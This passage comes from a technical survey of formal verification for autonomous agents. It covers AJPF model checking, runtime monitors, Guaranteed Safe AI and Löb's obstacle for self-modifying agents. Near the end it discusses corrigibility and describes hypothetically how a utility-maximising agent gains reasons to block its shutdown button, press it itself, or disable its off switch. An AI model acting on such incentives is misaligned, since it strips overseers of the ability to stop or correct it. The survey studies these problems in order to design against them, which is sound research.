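AJPF would still report a violation, because the formula doesn't quite match the requirement. A(courier, take(short)) stays true until the courier's next action. If the road closes just as the courier sets off, the courier loses its belief before the check at the end of that cycle. The formula thus requires the courier to keep believing that the road is clear after it has left. A better formula refers to the last check before departure. Without the agent's name, it is:

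$$\Box\big(A(\text{take(short)})\ \vee\ B(\text{clear(short)})\ \vee\ (B(\text{clear(short)})\ \mathsf{R}\ \neg A(\text{take(short)}))\big)$$

This means that if the courier has not taken the short road and does not believe the road is clear, it will not take that road until after a check at which it believes the road is clear. The first program violates this formula in the second cycle, and the repaired program satisfies it.

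Simply replacing A with ID in the original formula would let a worse program pass. If the courier took the short road as soon as it adopted the goal "travelled", without testing any belief, the action would enter and leave its intention within one cycle. The action would never be in the intention when the formula was checked, so the formula would be true whatever the courier believed.

### Measured costs

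To compare AJPF with the older translations, Dennis and colleagues rewrote an earlier AgentSpeak example in Gwendolen. Two robots find and burn two pieces of garbage on a 5 × 5 grid. The three tools checked the same property, that the first robot at some point has a particular belief and a particular intention together:

| Tool | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| JPF, older translation | 236,946 | 18 hours |
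| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF explored a tenth as many states as the older JPF version, but spent about 1.4 seconds on each, roughly five times as long. The comparison is loose because JPF had changed in the meantime. AJPF is slow because every step of an agent takes many Java instructions. In an example from the manual, AJPF checked two rescue robots in 14 seconds, generating 2,055 states and executing about 117 million instructions, or 57,000 per state.

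Dennis and colleagues also checked a simple market in which a manager offers a task to one agent after another. With three bidders and one task, checking each of six properties required between 79 and 294 states. Temporal operators accounted for most of the difference. In principle, the belief and goal operators are no harder to check than ordinary facts, because the automaton treats them the same way.

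### Exporting the model to SPIN and PRISM

AJPF spends most of its time executing Java, and it repeats that work for every property. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster therefore had AJPF explore the program once and export the resulting graph for another model checker. Each state in the graph has a number and a list showing whether facts such as B(courier, clear(short)) are true or false in that state.

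The export to SPIN was tested on an agent that assigns positions to four satellites. Checking the simplest of six properties took 11 minutes 20 seconds in AJPF alone and one second longer with SPIN, but SPIN's share of the time never exceeded 24 seconds. Checking the first five properties separately in AJPF took 80 minutes in total, whereas by the reported timings one exported model could be used to check all six in about 23 minutes. AJPF alone could not check the sixth property because it ran out of stack space while building the automaton.

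Export has a disadvantage for liveness properties. When AJPF itself checks ◇delivered, it can stop following a run as soon as the delivery happens. An exported model meant for several properties has to include everything that happens afterwards.

Exporting the graph to PRISM allows probabilistic properties to be checked. The Java environment can attach a probability to each outcome of a random choice, and AJPF copies them into the graph. For example, for an unmanned aircraft whose radar works 90% of the time, AJPF by itself can check that the aircraft evades if it believes a collision is coming. PRISM can also compute the probability that it evades when a collision really is coming, which is 0.9. The largest version, with an air-traffic controller as a second agent, had 408 states and took 19 seconds to export and 1.3 seconds to check.

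Probabilities can also be more informative about liveness. In one of the manual's examples, a robot searches a grid for a person who moves about at random. The LTL formula ◇found is false because on some infinite run the two never meet, but the robot finds the person with probability 1.

The exported model is a Markov chain, in which every choice has a probability. This includes the choice of which agent acts next, and by default AJPF gives each agent an equal chance. A result for several agents is therefore an average over the orders in which they might act. A Markov decision process would leave the order unspecified, and PRISM could then find the worst case.

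### vGOAL and quantitative BDI checking

In *vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet describe a variant of GOAL that keeps the original's beliefs, goals and rules but leaves out features that decision-making does not need. Each variable has a finite range, and no rule may depend on its own negation, so the rules always give a single set of conclusions. In each cycle the agent works out which parts of its current goal it has not yet achieved and derives an action from them. If no action is possible, it may send messages to other agents.

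A translator uses the vGOAL interpreter to generate the reachable states, then writes a model for the model checker NuSMV or Storm. NuSMV checks CTL formulas, which, unlike LTL formulas, can express that some run reaches the goal without an error. Storm checks PCTL formulas on a Markov chain. To build the chain, the translator multiplies the success probabilities of the agents' actions and rescales the results to sum to 1. If an agent has two possible actions and neither has a stated probability, each gets 0.5, so the chain treats a choice that the program leaves open as random.

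Yang and Holvoet tested the method on three warehouse robots that carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off point. The robots have to keep their batteries charged and stay in safe locations. Three of their ten scenarios show how the cost grows:

| Deliveries per robot | States | Generating the model | NuSMV | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,799 | 90 seconds | 2 seconds | 7 seconds |
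| 2 | 22,572 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 45,743 | 6 hours 57 minutes | 24 minutes | 36 minutes |

The number of states grows 25-fold from the first row to the last, and the time to generate them grows 277-fold. As with AJPF, generating the model takes far longer than checking it.

For large systems, Yang and Holvoet suggest looking for errors in smaller ones first. They replaced the last scenario with three systems of one robot each, and eight systems in which three robots make one delivery each. Checking all eleven took about 25 minutes, compared with more than seven hours for the full model. Any error found this way is also an error in the full specification. However, this method could miss a fault that appears only when one robot starts its second delivery while another is still on its first.

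In 2023, Archibald, Calder and others took a different approach to probabilities by giving the BDI language CAN a semantics as a Markov decision process. Actions have random outcomes, but the agent's choices of event, plan and intention are left unresolved. PRISM or Storm can then find the worst case over those choices, or the choices that make success most likely. This is more informative than a Markov chain when the designer has not yet decided how the agent should choose between plans.

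### State explosion and its remedies

BDI languages rarely contain random choices of their own. According to Dennis, a program's runs branch mainly because agents can act in different orders and because sensor readings and messages can vary. These possibilities multiply, and in Dennis and colleagues' market and auction examples, the number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents.

AJPF reduces the number of states in several ways:

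- It treats some stretches of code, such as the agents' start-up, as a single step with no return points inside.
- It ignores counters and statistics when comparing states, so two states that differ only in these count as the same.
- It merges instructions that affect only one thread of the program.
- Users can make it check properties only where runs branch, but it may then miss a short-lived state, such as an action that waits briefly in an intention.
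- Its standard environment for verification changes the sensor readings only after an action. This leaves out, for example, a road that closes while the courier is still deliberating.

The last two are faster because they check less. Bordini and others also developed slicing for AgentSpeak. Slicing removes parts of a program that cannot affect the property, but AIL did not include it in 2011.

Another option is to build a model checker directly on an agent language's interpreter. Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk built one for a subset of GOAL in 2010. Yang and Holvoet report that this model checker was faster than AJPF and another tool on a simple block-moving problem. But it used no techniques for reducing the number of states, and its developers tested it only on single agents.

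### What still has to be trusted

AJPF checks the agent program as AIL's interpreter runs it. Dennis and colleagues implemented a variant of GOAL's published semantics and did not prove the two equivalent. If the deployed agent runs on another interpreter, the result holds only if the two interpreters behave alike. Developers may prefer a language's standard interpreter because it is often faster and more up to date.

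The checker could also be wrong. JPF recognises earlier states by hashes, short codes computed from their contents. If two different states had the same hash, the search could skip one of them. Dennis and colleagues consider AJPF's handling of LTL less well assured than SPIN's, but using SPIN adds a translator and a second tool to trust. If the software needs certification, both tools may have to be qualified. vGOAL's translator comes with a pen-and-paper proof that its models are equivalent to the specification, but the proof assumes that the vGOAL interpreter implements the semantics correctly.

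The 2024 release of AIL and AJPF still needs Java 8, which came out in 2014, because its bundled version of JPF does not work with later versions of Java. PRISM is more up to date, and He and Parker extended its version for games in 2026.

AJPF does not check the code that carries out the agent's actions. When the courier performs take(short), ordinary control code steers the robot. During the check, a Java class written by the verifier stands in for the controls, the sensors and the road.

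## From verified decisions to behaviour in the world

AJPF can prove that the courier sets off down the short road only if it believes the road is clear. It can't prove that the road really is clear. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, therefore change the property. In place of □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", they check

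$$\Box\,B\,\neg\text{bad}$$

and describe it as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Similarly, ◇good becomes ◇B good, so the agent only has to believe at some point that it has succeeded.

Strictly, the formula requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. A courier with no information about the road never believes either that it is closed or that it is open, so it satisfies □¬B closed but violates □B¬closed. Dennis, Fisher and Webster use the weaker form in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*. AJPF's belief operator applies only to simple facts, so a designer who wants the stronger form needs a positive fact, such as "clear", for the agent to believe.

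### When the sensor is wrong

Let "bad" mean that the courier is driving on a closed road, and suppose its road sensor is stuck on "clear":

| Moment | Short road | Sensor reports | Courier believes | Courier's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | clear | clear | load |
| 2 | closed | clear | clear | take the short road |
| 3 | closed | clear | clear | drive on |

The courier believes throughout that it is not on a closed road, so □B¬bad is true, but it is on one from the second moment, so □¬bad is false. Even the repaired courier program, which tests its belief just before leaving, can produce this run. The converse also fails, because if the sensor wrongly reports a closure while the courier is on an open road, □B¬bad is false although nothing bad has happened.

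Getting from beliefs to the world takes a second premise:

$$\Box B\neg\text{bad}\ \wedge\ \Box(B\neg\text{bad}\rightarrow\neg\text{bad})\ \rightarrow\ \Box\neg\text{bad}$$

The second premise is that the courier is right whenever it believes it is not on a closed road. AJPF can check the first premise, but the second is about the sensor and the road, so it needs evidence from outside AJPF.

The unmanned aircraft described earlier could have false beliefs about the world because its radar misses one threat in ten. In a fuller model by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, the aircraft also takes off, deals with air-traffic control and may be told to land or change heading. The probability that it evades a perceptible threat then drops from 0.9 to 0.3. The 0.3 is not its chance of avoiding a collision, because landing or turning may also take it out of danger.

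### Reasons for checking beliefs

Dennis and colleagues argue that nobody can exhaustively verify a system together with the real world. To prove that something bad never happens (□¬bad), a verifier has to model the system's surroundings, and the assumptions about those surroundings end up deep in the model's code, where users and even the modellers may overlook them. A proof about the agent's beliefs needs no detailed model of the world, so anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about the world from it has to state the missing assumptions openly.

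The usual alternative is a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between modes and uses equations to describe continuous motion within each mode. It can represent braking distances well but handles complicated decisions poorly. It is also a model of the program rather than the program itself.

Dennis and colleagues mainly consider agents that replace a human pilot or operator in systems whose controls engineers already trust. They want to know whether the agent makes the decisions the operator would have made with the same information. This is a sensible test of the agent program, but users may expect more of the machine, since a pilot who relies on a faulty altimeter can decide correctly and still crash.

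### Supplying every percept

The method depends on separating decisions from control. In the satellites that Dennis and colleagues studied, ordinary control software handles continuous quantities such as fuel pressure. A component called the abstraction engine turns these into simple facts, such as "this thruster is broken", and the agent decides what to do about them. Verification has five steps:

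1. Write the agent program and list the inputs that can reach it.
2. Model check the program while supplying every combination of those inputs.
3. Add assumptions about the environment as logical statements, and derive further properties from them.
4. If the program changes, return to the first step. If only the assumptions change, redo the third.
5. For several agents, check each one separately and combine the results by deduction.

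The inputs in the second step are percepts (the facts that sensors report) and messages from other agents. With four yes-or-no percepts there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the checker tries them all each time the agent acts. If it finds no violation, the property holds whatever the sensors report, as long as the list of inputs is complete and the readings change only when the agent acts. But a violation may depend on a combination that never occurs. Dennis and colleagues let the checker try the combination in which a driver is braking and accelerating at once, and point out that a broken sensor might report this.

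The third step is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning. The verifier proves that the agent has property P if its surroundings satisfy assumption A, and someone else establishes A, for instance by testing the sensors.

### Rescue robots

In the simplest study, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. By itself this doesn't mean that the robot finds anyone. Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions:

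- The robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square.
- It believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person does not move.

An automatic prover then derived that the robot eventually finds the person. If the robot never saw the person, it would visit every square, including the person's, and its sensors would detect the person there. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the person could keep moving into squares the robot has already searched.

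A second robot lifts the rubble. AJPF checked separately that the searcher sends a message after finding someone, and that the lifter frees the person after receiving one. Together, these results imply that if every message arrives and the searcher believes it has found the person, the lifter eventually believes the person is free. A more realistic lifter keeps working until its sensors report that the rubble has gone. AJPF can't prove that this lifter succeeds, because the sensors may never do so. It proved only that if the lifter believes someone is trapped, it eventually intends to free them or believes they are free.

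### Satellites

The satellite program was a harder test because its developers had not written it with verification in mind. Each satellite must take a position in a formation. It has thrusters on three axes, each with two fuel lines, and can switch lines if one breaks. The developers had tested the program in simulation, with a "gremlin" agent that caused hardware failures, and on a physical rig where they pushed satellites off course.

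Model checking still exposed cases that the program did not handle. A thruster might break after the satellite had already abandoned its manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster might fail again. The developers added plans for these cases. The final program gave these results for a satellite assigned to the middle of a line:

| What the satellite eventually believes | Thrusters that may fail | States | Time |
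|---|---|---|---|
| It is holding its position | none | 33 | 10 seconds |
| It is holding its position or has a broken thruster | all three | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| It is holding its position | one | 2,890 | 7 minutes |

All three results assume that the satellite gets a plan when it asks for one. The first and third also assume that carrying out the plan works. The third further assumes that switching fuel lines repairs the thruster. Dennis and colleagues left the other two thrusters out of the third check because the automaton for the property became too large. The checker therefore did not supply every possible percept, although the published tables show which ones it did.

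They also report that the lead satellite never believes it has given another satellite two positions at once. The printed formula is weaker because, for a satellite on the left, it excludes only the belief that the satellite is also in both the middle and right positions, so a leader that believed the satellite was on the left and in the middle would still satisfy the formula.

### Cars

Loos and others used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that cars do not collide if each accelerates only when the gap in front is safe. Dennis and colleagues built on this proof with a cruise control agent that also tries to reach the speed limit and follows British rules on overtaking. They used AJPF to verify that the agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe, and changes lane only when it believes doing so is safe. They reported no faults in the agent. Its extra goals therefore don't interfere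 with the condition in the motion proof, provided that the software correctly determines what is safe.

That proviso matters because the formula that Dennis and colleagues print for a safe gap leaves out the distance the car covers at its current speed before it reacts. Suppose a car at its top speed of 30 metres per second approaches a stationary one, can take a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The printed formula accepts any gap above 90 metres, but the car needs 120, including the 30 it covers before it starts to brake. The error may be only in print, but checking the agent's beliefs could not reveal an error like this, because the agent receives "safe" as a percept.

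Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, verified a simulated taxi on a grid. If obstacles surround the taxi and it can't avoid a collision, it has to choose the obstacle that will damage it least. They reported no fault after AJPF explored 25,465 states. The check covered one starting position, one ride and three fixed obstacles, with every possible assignment of low, moderate or high damage. The formula refers to the taxi's beliefs about damage and to the collision it adopts as a goal, so the result depends on the damage labels being right. Fernandes and colleagues present this as a first result that does not yet deal with real roads.

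### Letting an operator see the belief

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* describes a design for the nuclear industry that lets people examine the beliefs behind a robot's decisions. All information in the robot passes through a "Central Executive", which contains a BDI agent and a component that explains the agent's choices. In the worked example, a rover patrols a store of radioactive waste. If it goes to point C instead of point B, the operator can ask why. The rover answers that its sensors report an obstacle on the way to B, and it could show a picture of the obstacle. The operator can then judge whether the belief was true.

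An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to a point near a waste drum. The agent tries the instruction without moving, and the explainer reports which rule blocked the move. Each question tests one situation, whereas AJPF searches all of them. The October 2022 paper leaves the implementation to future work.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, explain that nobody can confirm an assumption about the environment before knowing which environment the system will run in. They therefore verify the component before deployment and monitor the environment afterwards. The monitor needs verification too, because the software library that delivers the inputs may change their format, and an alarm should correspond to a real violation.

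In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) generated both the model for AJPF and the monitor from a single description of the environment. Their cruise-control agent has four percepts: the gap is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. With all combinations of percepts allowed, AJPF needed 4,906 states and about half an hour to verify that once the car has believed the gap is safe, it always eventually believes either that the gap is safe or that it is braking. They then assumed that the driver never uses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which reduced the search to 1,677 states and about eight minutes.

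The assumptions can also hide a fault. Ferrando and colleagues changed the agent so that it no longer overrides the driver. This makes the property false in general, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe gap prevents the car from braking, but AJPF still verified it under the two assumptions. In simulation the driver could crash the car this way, and the monitor reported a violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. During testing, developers can use such a report to correct the assumptions and verify again. After deployment, the system can respond by handing control to a human or a fail-safe mechanism.

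The generated model also has to agree with the description. As worded, the two assumptions allow ten of the sixteen combinations of percepts. The rule that Ferrando and colleagues print for generating the model allows only four, because it requires exactly one percept from each excluded pair. It rules out the case where the driver touches neither pedal, which the monitor would accept. If the software follows the printed rule, the car could behave in ways that AJPF never checked, and the monitor would not raise an alarm. Ferrando and colleagues leave for future work a proof that the translation is faithful.

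Their monitor also reads from the same abstraction engine as the agent, so it can detect a forbidden combination of percepts but not a single false percept. It would miss the courier's stuck sensor. To catch that fault, a monitor would need an independent source, such as reports from other vehicles.

Proving anything useful about a perception neural network, its camera and the weather together is infeasible. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead presents a method that automatically computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe. A monitor then checks the outputs against this assumption. Because the assumption is the weakest possible, it does not restrict the system unnecessarily.

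A monitor can also extend a guarantee. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), checking the design assumptions at run time kept a vehicle safe in more environments than those assumptions covered. However, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues write in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) that developers often keep assurance before and after deployment separate, so the overall safety argument can't adapt when the system changes.

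### Learning the probabilities

An assumption such as "the crash risk is 0.1" needs an estimate rather than an alarm. Bayesian methods start with an estimate p₀ that counts as much as n₀ observations. After n real trips with k crashes, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{n_0}{n_0+n}\,p_0+\frac{n}{n_0+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}$$

Suppose the courier's designer gives the estimate of 0.1 the weight of 100 trips, and the courier then crashes on 10 of its first 50. The new estimate is (100 × 0.1 + 10)/150, or about 0.133. If a crash has a utility of −20, the two roads now have equal expected utility, and one more crash would make the long road better.

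The starting estimate is often a guess, because experts rarely know the probability of a single step in a model. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters for Quantitative Verification*, derive it from overall results that people can observe. In their example, a robot gets into position beside a fruit with probability 0.9 and tries to pick it. The attempt fails with probability x, and after a failure the robot starts again with probability y. The overall chance of success is

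$$\frac{0.9\,(1-x)}{1-0.9\,xy}$$

A similar formula gives the expected time. Suppose past missions show that the robot succeeds 80% of the time and takes 4.75 seconds on average. Solving the two equations gives x ≈ 0.32 and y ≈ 0.81, and from these one can predict unmeasured energy use. Gerasimou and Zhao's tool works with whole distributions instead of averages, and uses an evolutionary search to find the values that fit best. In a controlled experiment, its mean estimates were within 0.004 of the true values. The tool supplies only the starting estimates, and other methods update them while the system runs. A model can also fit the data well but omit a possible event, such as the robot damaging the tree.

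### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about outcomes, not just decisions. Their proposal has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model.

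The courier example has this form on a small scale. Its Markov decision process is the world model, P≤0.05[F crashed] is the specification, and a probabilistic model checker is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to include too many possible outcomes rather than too few where it can't be exact.

A specification about beliefs might say that a chatbot must never give advice that it believes to be harmful. Checking this would require a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult because nobody can read its internal workings. AJPF, by contrast, can read a BDI agent's beliefs directly from memory. A proof about outcomes doesn't require access to beliefs, and the verifier can check a single output, such as a planned route, without examining the system that produced it.

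Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how trustworthy they are, from black-box simulators, through models that experts have audited, to models verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The highest level uses no world model, and its proof covers all possible worlds. Verifying an agent against every possible percept is similar, but it covers only what can reach the agent's inputs, so it yields guarantees only about the agent's decisions.

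### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply, among other things, that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most 0.001 per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least 0.999ⁿ. This lower bound falls quickly, to about 0.37 after 1,000 steps.

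Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system powerful enough to be seriously dangerous must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a plan needs only one route that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every way of failing. The system's world model may also be impossible to audit. They accept that accuracy and readability may conflict, especially in models of people. They propose allowing each person a range of possible behaviours and proving safety across the whole range. The range can't be too wide, because if the model allows pedestrians to step out at any moment, no moving car can be proved safe.

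Their most general reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Dennis and colleagues defend their method much the same way.

Specifications are also difficult to write. "Harm" has disputed borderline cases, and an easily measured substitute may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it. A courier company that minimised reported collisions, for example, might get fewer reports instead of fewer collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most other approaches also need a formal objective, and that AI systems could help to write and criticise specifications. They suggest starting with narrow tasks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such systems would be useful, but they avoid the problem of defining harm in general.

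Proofs also took a great deal of work in 2024, even for simple properties of software. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to do much of the proving, with a small proof checker confirming the result. People would then have to trust the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long, but not the AI that found the proof. Making proofs easier would not address the other two objections, because a proof checker can't verify that the world model is accurate or that the specification is the right one.

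The 2024 paper is a proposal. Its examples range from translating programs between languages, where researchers had already solved simple cases, to household robots and medical diagnosis. By 2026, researchers in probabilistic verification had supplied some of the parts it needs. The method of He and Parker proves properties for a range of probabilities, the verified solver of 2025 accounts for rounding errors, and Gerasimou and Zhao's tool estimates probabilities from observations. All three start from a model whose states and transitions an engineer has already written down, so someone would first have to build that model for a general-purpose assistant.

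## Proofs about agents that modify or replace themselves

In the methods described so far, people verify an agent with their own tools, and the agent's program then stays the same. Suppose instead that the courier can install a new version of its software, but only after it has itself proved that the new version is safe. A theorem of mathematical logic limits what the courier can prove.

### Löb's theorem and the successor

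Let Safe(a) mean that the action a does no harm. The courier takes an action a only after proving Safe(a) in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough to reason about programs and proofs. Installing new software is one of its actions. The new software follows the same rule with the same theory but finds better plans.

The courier can't predict everything the new version will do, because it would then already have the better plans. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, point out that an agent can reason only abstractly about a more powerful reasoner. By reading the new code, though, the courier can prove that

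$$\text{the new version takes } a\ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{Prov}(\mathrm{Safe}(a))$$

where Prov(φ) means "T proves φ". To conclude that the action really is safe, it also needs

$$\mathrm{Prov}(\mathrm{Safe}(a))\rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(a)$$

This looks harmless, since it means only that T's proofs about safety are reliable. But Löb proved in 1955 that a theory like T can prove Prov(φ) → φ only if it can already prove φ. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability:

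$$L\leftrightarrow(\mathrm{Prov}(L)\rightarrow\varphi)$$

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves Prov(L) → φ, because L is equivalent to it.
2. T also proves Prov(L), because it can check the proof of L line by line.
3. From these two results, T proves φ. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves Prov(L) → Prov(φ).
4. Now assume that T proves Prov(φ) → φ. Together with step 3, this gives a proof in T of Prov(L) → φ.
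5. That formula is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. T therefore proves Prov(L), and by step 4 it proves φ.

When φ is Safe(a), if T proved for every action that the action is safe if T proves it safe, T would prove every action safe, including driving off a collapsed bridge. When φ is a contradiction, the same argument gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

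The old courier could still check each of the new version's proofs as it arrived, but then it could never hand over control.

### Partial solutions and their costs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this obstacle in their work on "tiling agents". *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) explains that a set of properties tiles if no self-modification will change those properties when both an agent and its successor have them.

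The simplest partial solution gives each successor a weaker theory. A theory T₁₀₀ can prove that the proofs of T₉₉ are reliable, T₉₉ can do the same for T₉₈, and so on. The courier can then replace itself 100 times, but the last version can't approve another. Each version can also prove less than the one before, even though it is meant to be an upgrade. A reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, suggested that some finite number of replacements should be enough. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that this helps in a sense but doesn't address the underlying problem, which is that the best current models of abstract reasoning can't handle self-reference.

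Another solution keeps the theories equally strong but adds a condition. Theory Tₙ accepts the proofs of Tₙ₊₁ provided that the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory. Tₙ can check this for any particular number but can't prove it for all numbers, which prevents Löb's argument from applying. However, these theories also prove that some number does encode such a contradiction, so an agent that used them would believe that ZF is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes.

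Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's third approach adds an unknown number k to the theory. If k is above 0 and the theory proves φ, the agent may conclude φ with k − 1 in place of k. The goal becomes "stay safe for the next k steps", and each replacement uses up one step. Since k can be any number, the argument covers any finite chain of successors. However, k has no clear meaning for an agent in the world.

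### Reflection in HOL4

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) develops a related idea, model polymorphism, in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). Kumar and others had already defined HOL inside HOL4, so there are two copies of the logic. Users prove theorems in the outer HOL, and some of those theorems are about the inner HOL.

Given a statement φ, the software produces a theorem of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". The software relies on an earlier soundness theorem, which states that everything inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. It builds a model that copies the types and constants that φ mentions, and proves that φ is true in this model exactly when it is true outside it. This took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script.

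By Gödel's theorem, outer HOL needs an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite size too large to reach by taking power sets of smaller sets or by combining fewer, smaller sets. Kumar's earlier work directly assumed a model of set theory, and *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the new assumption as a simpler axiom.

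This theorem covers only one replacement, because a proof in inner HOL can't use the extra assumption. To cover more, let C(t) mean roughly that there are t such cardinals, each larger than the last. Let Safe(t, v) mean that the program v, and any updates it permits, behave safely for t updates. The courier installs v only if it has a proof in inner HOL that

$$\forall t\,\big(C(t)\rightarrow\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)\big)$$

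The software proves that, for every v with such a proof,

$$\forall t\,\big(C(t+1)\rightarrow\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)\big)$$

The conclusion is slightly weaker because it needs one more cardinal. But the original courier is safe for t + 1 updates if every version it installs is safe for t, so C(t + 1) implies that the original is safe for t + 1 updates. Someone also has to verify the original courier's behaviour before any update. Together, the two results have the form that the courier requires of its successors, so a successor can use the same argument for the next version.

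The number of cardinals still falls by one with each update, as in the chain from T₁₀₀ down to T₀, but nobody has to choose the starting number because the proof covers every t. At the top level, we have to assume C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this assumption is true in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger cardinal that set theorists often assume exists.

### The unfinished Botworld agent

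Kumar and Fallenstein wanted to use this method for an agent in Botworld, a simulated world whose robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. They wanted the agent to replace itself with a provably safe agent of the same general design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a particular robot is never destroyed.

In this design, a suggester, which may be complicated and unreliable, proposes a command together with a proof that the command is no worse than a default. A short, trusted verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the robot carries out the proposed command, and otherwise it carries out the default. A bad suggester can therefore fail to find a better command, but it can't make the robot choose one that is provably worse than the default.

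That protection relies on ordinary logic, in which new information never invalidates a proof. Expected utilities, however, change with new information. Suppose the courier's suggester has seen that the short road is closed. It could omit that observation and submit a correct calculation based on the old probability of 0.9 that the road is clear.

By January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had formalised Botworld, designed the suggester–verifier and proved part of its correctness, but they had not built the self-modifying agent. They were still working on the library for model polymorphism and on Candle, a theorem prover meant to verify itself. One difficulty was that the suggester's proofs had to include a complete internal copy of Botworld, and the 2015 software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein estimated that the agent would take another four person-years,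 on top of more than 25 already spent on the tools it relied on.

An external reviewer of the 2015 paper had pointed out the same gap. The paper uses self-updating programs as motivation, but the reviewer wrote that "it appears that no such scenarios have been explored concretely yet." The reviewer also found no program within HOL that could check the inner proofs, and a self-updating system would need one. Soares agreed with this assessment.

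Two internal reviewers doubted that the problem would matter in practice, because they expected AI systems to rely on heuristics rather than proofs. Soares agreed that practical systems would probably not be based on logic, and wrote that building them out of theorem provers was never the goal. But he argued that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates a method that fails at self-reference.

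Some coding agents now edit their own programs and choose among the new versions by test results. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score on a coding benchmark can be a poor predictor of how well its later modifications will perform. Selecting by scores avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but it doesn't prove that a successor is safe.

### Shutdown as a specification

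If nobody can prove that every successor will be safe, people need to be able to stop or correct an agent. An agent that permits this is called corrigible. Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky set out what it requires in 2015, and Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their conditions:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not stop people from pressing the button.
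- It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
- Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

A utility-based agent violates these conditions easily. If the courier expects a utility of 7 from continuing and 0 from being shut down, it has a reason to protect itself from the button. If the designer raises the utility of shutdown to 10, the courier has a reason to press the button itself.

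Nayebi proves that no single reward can satisfy all five conditions in every environment with three features: a shutdown action after which all rewards are 0, an action that replaces the agent's future rewards with a higher constant, and catastrophic states that wrongly receive positive rewards. The policy that maximizes reward avoids shutdown as long as continuing is worth more than 0, and replaces the rewards whenever it can.

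### Nayebi's five-part utility

Nayebi's alternative splits the utility into five parts. In the basic game, an assistant can act at once and disable its off switch, propose an action and wait for a human's answer, or shut itself off. It also sends messages. The assistant and the human may each see only part of the situation. The weights below are an example for the courier:

| Part | Value | Weight |
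|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting itself off | α₁ = 200 |
| Switch access | 0, minus any expected change in whether the switch works | α₂ = 150 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence is true, −1 otherwise | α₃ = 110 |
| Low impact | 0, minus the average change in how well other goals could be met | α₄ = 100 |
| Task | between −B and B, with B = 20 | α₅ = 1 |

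The weights have to fall from each part to the next and meet three further conditions:

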